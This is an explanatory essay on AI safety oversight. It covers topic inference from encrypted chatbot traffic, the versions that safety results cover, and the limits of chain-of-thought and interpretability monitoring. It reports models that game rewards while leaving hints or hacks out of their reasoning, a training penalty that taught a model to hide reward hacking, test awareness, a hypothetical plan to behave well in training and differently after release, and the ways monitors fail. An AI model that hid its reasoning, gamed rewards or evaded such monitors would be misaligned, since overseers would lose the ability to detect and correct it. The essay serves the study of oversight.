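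They measured success with a score that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score for any model was 71.2%.

Real surveillance is harder because very few conversations are about any one topic. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, a classifier that wrongly flags one unrelated conversation in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms for at most one correct hit. McDonald and Bar Or projected that, with targets this rare, an eavesdropper on the same 17 models could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms.

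This projection is fragile because the experiment had too few unrelated conversations to show that false alarms are much rarer than one in 10,000. The projected precision for each model is either 100% or at most 10.5%, which suggests that a single false alarm in the test was enough to lower a model's precision from 100% to that range. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the test data limits these estimates. But the attack improved when the classifiers had more training data, and an eavesdropper could also combine several conversations from the same person.

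McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models tested. Fake messages typically doubled or tripled traffic. Random text hides the length of each token but leaves the timing unchanged. Its effect also partly averages out over a long answer, as with the random delays that programmers tried against timing attacks. Sending messages of equal size at a fixed rate would protect users better but would use more bandwidth and slow the answers.

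OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their main data. Some other providers declined to add protections or did not reply. Microsoft says that random text on its Azure service reduces the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk. A score of 92.9% is still high, so Microsoft's judgement depends largely on how hard it is to find rare conversations in real traffic. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

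Traffic can also reveal which model someone is using. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports 93.2% accuracy, which fell to 69.5% when an application reworded the prompts. According to the study, defences need to change the overall pattern of traffic because the attacks combine the sizes, timing and bursts of messages.

### Which version a safety result covers

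The claim that "the model refuses 95% of harmful requests" is incomplete without a description of the version tested. For a language model, this includes the number format of the weights and the KV cache, the tokenizer, any image processing, the serving software and the chip type. Developers should test through the same interface as their users and repeat the test whenever any of these changes. They should also run important prompts many times, at different levels of server load.

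Nobody can test every combination, especially for models that anyone can download and modify, but a developer can list the quantized formats its safety results cover, so that people who use another format know they need their own tests. Quick checks can help decide where to test most thoroughly. Kadadekar's check measures how much quantization changes the wording of a model's refusals. It flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous combinations in the study and rated 23 of the 45 quantized versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned the check on the same 45 versions, so it would need recalibration before use on other systems.

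Testing a model's answers also can't show whether an eavesdropper can infer what they are about, because even a safe answer is sent in encrypted messages whose sizes can reveal the topic. A provider that promises private conversations has to record its own encrypted traffic and try to classify it by topic, as McDonald and Bar Or did.

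## Overseeing AI models through their reasoning text and internal features

Tests of a model's answers can't show how it arrived at them. An agent that copied an answer from the testing software's files may submit the same result as one that solved the problem. Developers therefore also study two descriptions of the model's computation. One is the chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. The other comes from interpretability research, which tries to translate the numbers inside a network into concepts people understand. Both are abstractions of a computation too large for anyone to follow directly, and both can leave out the part that matters for safety.

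### Why models write down their reasoning

A neural network produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of calculations, called a forward pass. It can feed the result back to the beginning only by writing a token, which the next pass takes as input. A model can add 7 and 5 in a single pass without writing anything down, but a long multiplication usually takes more steps than one pass allows, so the model has to write intermediate results and work from them.

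The text is therefore part of how the model does hard calculations, but it can leave out anything the model can do in one pass. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought nevertheless presented it as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous (16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems), though these counts are small.

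### Hints that models used without mentioning

Researchers call a chain of thought (CoT) faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's answer. They can't compare the text with the real reasoning directly, so they change something in the question that affects the answer and check whether the text mentions it. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* traces much of this research to two papers from 2023. In one, Turpin and colleagues built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as whether the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt was option A. The feature changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

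*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, using a three-step test.

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others should have worried anyone reading the reasoning, such as a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answers.

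Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The models often constructed an argument for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. More reinforcement learning on difficult problems made Claude's reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

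The researchers also trained models in environments where a hint led to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit this in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Someone who reads a chain of thought that argues for option A on the merits would predict that the model would also choose A without the hint, but in these cases it had chosen a different answer. The chain of thought is therefore a poor abstraction for predicting what the model would do in other circumstances, even if each step looks reasonable.

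### Incomplete or unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test wrongly treats omission as misrepresentation. A network does many calculations at once, and any readable account must condense them. A hint can influence the reasoning that produces the answer even if that reasoning never contains the words "the professor". A model can also repeat a hint without using it. A check that looks only for a mention of the hint would get both cases wrong.

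The objection is right about what the test measures but only partly answers Anthropic's result. If the models had left out hints to save space, their unfaithful reasoning should have been shorter. For Claude it was longer, averaging 2,064 tokens compared with 1,439 when it mentioned the hint. The objection also rests on experiments with small models, of 3 to 8 billion weights, which developers had not trained to reason at length.

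Researchers can also edit a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that in the second of the 2023 papers, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. Suppose a model's reasoning contains the line "12 × 4 = 48", and a researcher changes 48 to 46 and lets the model continue. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was using that line. If it doesn't, the model either corrected the mistake or obtained the answer some other way. Lanham and colleagues' results varied with the model and the task, so a single faithfulness score for a model can be misleading.

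### Tasks that need written steps

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR (2025) accepted that a chain of thought should not all be taken at face value, but asked whether it contains enough for developers to monitor models. Its researchers repeated the hint experiments with clues of varying difficulty. When the clues were so complicated that models could use them only by working something out in writing, the models almost always revealed what they were doing.

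The simple hints in Anthropic's paper did not test this, because a model can notice that a professor prefers A and choose A within a single forward pass. One reader made the same point in a comment on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, arguing that the most dangerous plans would take much more reasoning. For example, a model might behave well during training so that developers won't change it, then behave differently after release. To do so, it would have to work out what the developers want, what they can see and when the situation has changed.

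METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that requires memory or planning, rather than as a narrative of everything the model considered. On this view, developers can learn a lot from how a model uses the scratchpad even when some of its reasoning never appears there. Researchers have since distinguished faithfulness from monitorability, which is how easily someone can detect a problem from the text. According to *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its chain of thought omits key factors, and monitorability differs sharply between model families.

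METR's argument depends on dangerous reasoning being too hard to do in one pass, and models are getting better at reasoning without writing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A developer that relies on METR's argument therefore has to measure how much reasoning each new model can do without writing, although these findings don't show that current models can carry out a long deception that way.

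### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also remove information from reasoning text. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results.

| Measure | Change during training |
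|---|---|
| Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that its reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and reinforcement learning rewards both equally.

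A rough calculation shows how misleading the text became. If the model had hacked 1,000 times at the start, and hacks rose by the same 26% as their signs in the solutions, the number of hacks would have risen to 1,260.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Mentioned | 888 | 801 |

Hacks the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly would have fallen by only about 10%. Words about hacking fell by 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it mentioned. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have been more misleading than one that judged each hack separately.

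Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison covers only two runs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

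Avoiding such penalties may not be enough if a model can control its reasoning text in other ways. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

### Features inside the network

Interpretability researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it calculates during a forward pass, instead of its reasoning text. Reading activations one at a time rarely helps, because a single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts. The network can represent more concepts than it has activations by using a different combination of many activations, called a direction, for each concept.

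A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding these directions. It rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of features,

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + e,

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is present, and e is the error, the part of x that the features don't account for. Training adjusts the directions to make the error small while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal language".

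Suppose a network has only two activations, with the values 3 and 4.2, and the autoencoder describes them with one feature whose direction is (0.6, 0.8). The best strength for this feature is 5.16.

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4.2 |
| Reconstruction: 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) | 3.096 | 4.128 |
| Error | −0.096 | 0.072 |

The reconstruction is within about 3% of both numbers. But suppose a later part of the network calculates 4 times the first activation minus 3 times the second, and refuses a request if the result is below zero. With the original numbers, the result is 12 − 12.6 = −0.6, so the model refuses. With the reconstruction, it is 12.384 − 12.384 = 0, so the model complies, because all the information needed for the decision was in the reconstruction error.

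In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much a large autoencoder leaves out. They trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. It then predicted the next word about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Prediction improves slowly as computing power grows, so a tenfold reduction makes most sentences only slightly less predictable. But the reconstruction still lost about as much predictive ability as the other nine tenths of the computing power had added.

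An autoencoder can also lack a feature for a concept the model can use. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reported that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in an autoencoder with 34 million features. Someone searching the features for one of the missing boroughs might wrongly conclude that the model has no information about it. A search for features related to deception could mislead in the same way.

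### Tracing how features lead to an answer

Knowing which features are active does not explain how the network uses them. In 2025, Anthropic introduced circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from features and calculates how strongly each feature influences the others. The substitute is imperfect, so the researchers add its error back in to make the calculation end with the model's real answer. These errors appear in the resulting diagram as terms that nobody can interpret.

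In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than the diagram alone, because it tests a prediction based on the diagram.

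In another example, Claude answered correctly but described a method it had not used. To add 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Anthropic's researchers said circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams it produced captured only part of the model's computation, and following one for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The researchers had chosen many of the prompts, so that fraction is weak evidence of how often the method would work on the long and varied tasks of an AI agent.

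Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who seem to have harmful intentions. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each. The model got all of them right when they were asked alone, but only 48.1% when a sentence suggesting a harmful purpose came first, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Goel and colleagues traced the change to the network's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words it draws on. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature related to refusal, which stopped the relevant heads from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 86% of the lost accuracy, so the explanation accounts for most of the effect. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one behaviour in one small model.

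### When a simple model explains a network

Causal abstraction is the formal theory behind experiments that change a feature and observe the result. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work by Beckers and Halpern. Like the map α for processors, it connects detailed states of a network with states of a simpler model, here an algorithm. It adds the requirement that changing the network partway through its calculation has the same effect as making the matching change in the algorithm.

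A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might start by adding a and b or by adding b and c. Both methods always give the same total, so researchers can't tell from the answers which one the network uses. To find out, they can use an interchange intervention, which inserts an intermediate result from one calculation into another.

For example, a researcher can run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 7), then take the second run's activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum and copy them into the first run.

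| Proposed algorithm | Intermediate sum in the second run | Predicted answer in the first run after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Add a and b, then c | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Add b and c, then a | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

If the network outputs 12, the experiment supports the first algorithm. In general, let N(x, I) be the network's output for the input x after an intervention I, and let A(x, i) be the algorithm's output after the matching intervention i. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

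N(x, I) = A(x, i)

for every input and every intervention that the comparison covers. Researchers report the share of swaps for which this holds as the interchange-intervention accuracy.

To make a swap, researchers must know which activations hold the intermediate sum. A network may spread it over many activations, so they use an alignment map, φ, which converts the activations into new variables that correspond to parts of the algorithm. They swap one of these variables and then reverse the map to get ordinary activations back. The definition requires φ to be reversible but doesn't limit how complicated it can be.

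Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, there is a map that makes them match. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can look up whatever value the algorithm would have calculated from it.

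We can see why this is a problem in a hypothetical network that reads two bits and has a single activation, which depends on random weights.

| Input | Activation | Map 1: are the bits different? | Map 2: are both bits 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 0 | 1 |

The first map calculates whether the bits differ and the second whether both are 1, which makes the network appear to do these calculations when it does neither. Interventions don't rule this out if, as is also assumed, the rest of the network can produce every answer the algorithm might give. The map can then set activations to values that happen to lead to the required answer.

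Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to …", where the right answer is Mary. Using powerful maps, they matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Maps could also align the algorithm with the smallest trained models in the study, which couldn't do the task either.

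Most researchers avoid this problem by restricting φ to linear maps, which can only add up activations multiplied by fixed numbers. This restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. Researchers therefore risk missing real structure if they allow only simple maps, or finding structure that isn't there if they allow complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between simple and complicated maps.

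The result doesn't undermine every claim about what a network computes. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps achieved perfect accuracy as training progressed, which suggests that training creates structure that the maps detect. Researchers can use random networks as a control. If a map fits a trained network no better than a random one, the fit isn't evidence of what the network learned. The Dallas experiment is less exposed to the problem because the researchers used features they had already found instead of searching for a map that would produce the result they wanted.

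### Turning activations into words

Several tools from 2026 translate activations more directly into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a small change in the activations would make more likely, by averaging measurements from many places in many texts. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some places give very noisy measurements that distort the average. For example, if three places give 2, 2 and 20, the average is 8, which is far from all three. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into groups, makes a separate measurement for each, mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and then filters out misleading words.

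The J++ lens found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. It is still a single linear map for each stage of the network, so it can't do much calculation of its own and is unlikely to add structure that the network doesn't have. For the same reason, it could miss information that the network stores nonlinearly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder made from two copies of a language model. One copy learns to put a set of activations into words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from those words alone. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original.

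Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used this method to look for problems. Some descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, although it had not said so in its chain of thought. Developers want to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. In another evaluation, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misbehave. Agents given these descriptions did better than those without them.

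The training directly rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true or readable, so the two copies could in principle succeed by using a code in which an ordinary phrase stands for something else. A description might also contain a plausible guess that the first copy made from context, much as a powerful alignment map can supply an answer that the network never calculated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with independent methods, as anyone who uses the tool to investigate a new problem also needs to do.

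A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property of a model's activations. Researchers train it on cases where they already know the answer, such as runs with and without reward hacking. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the company Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and says its probes can detect it in real time and on a large scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Probes are also trained on examples that someone has recognised as reward hacking, so success on those examples doesn't establish that they would catch a new kind.

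### How much understanding oversight needs

Researchers disagree about whether tools with such gaps can make AI models safe to use. One view is that oversight requires nearly complete understanding. Developers want to rule out a hidden tendency to deceive them, and a list of features lets them do so only if it omits nothing important. If a description accounts for 95% of a model's activity, a dangerous plan could be in the other 5%. The features for London's boroughs show that a description can omit facts a model has learned well, and the toy refusal shows that a small error in a description can leave out a whole decision.

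This reasoning helped motivate Anthropic's earlier research. For years, its interpretability team mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in December 2026 that the team now prioritises work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and developers need help now to catch models misbehaving and find out why they do it. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

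A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The team had already found that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful requests. A researcher who wants to detect one known danger may not need a list of everything the network represents.

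The case for partial tools is that each one covers some of what the others miss. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same action is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than 1%. But if one dangerous action in ten is of a kind that none of the monitors can detect, the combination misses at least 10%, and adding more monitors of the same sort won't help. Lean's extra kernels had this weakness, since one of them shared the official kernel's Collatz bug. A combination also raises more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, the three together flag almost 3%, and people have to review them all.

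Monitoring both a model's chain of thought and its activations is more promising than using two monitors that both read the text. A model that leaves a hint out of its reasoning text still has to process the hint internally, so a tool that reads activations may find it. Test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 is a real example of this. No one has yet shown how often the two methods fail together, which matters more than how often either one succeeds.

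The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Partial tools can find problems, and a single well-supported finding, such as the refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, is useful however much of the network remains unexplained. But those who argue for near-complete understanding are right that partial tools can't show that a model has no problems left. Even a complete list of features wouldn't show this by itself, because someone would still have to recognise the dangerous combinations among millions of features. For now, developers who say a model is safe have to rely on many kinds of evidence and accept that some risk remains.

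Using a tool in training can also make it less informative. The penalty in Google's experiment led a model to write less about its shortcuts but keep taking them. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected reward hacking, training could similarly favour activations that the probe doesn't recognise. Developers can reduce this risk by using some monitors only to check the trained model. If they then discard every model that fails the check and train again until one passes, this also favours models that the monitor fails to catch, though much more weakly than a penalty at every training step would.
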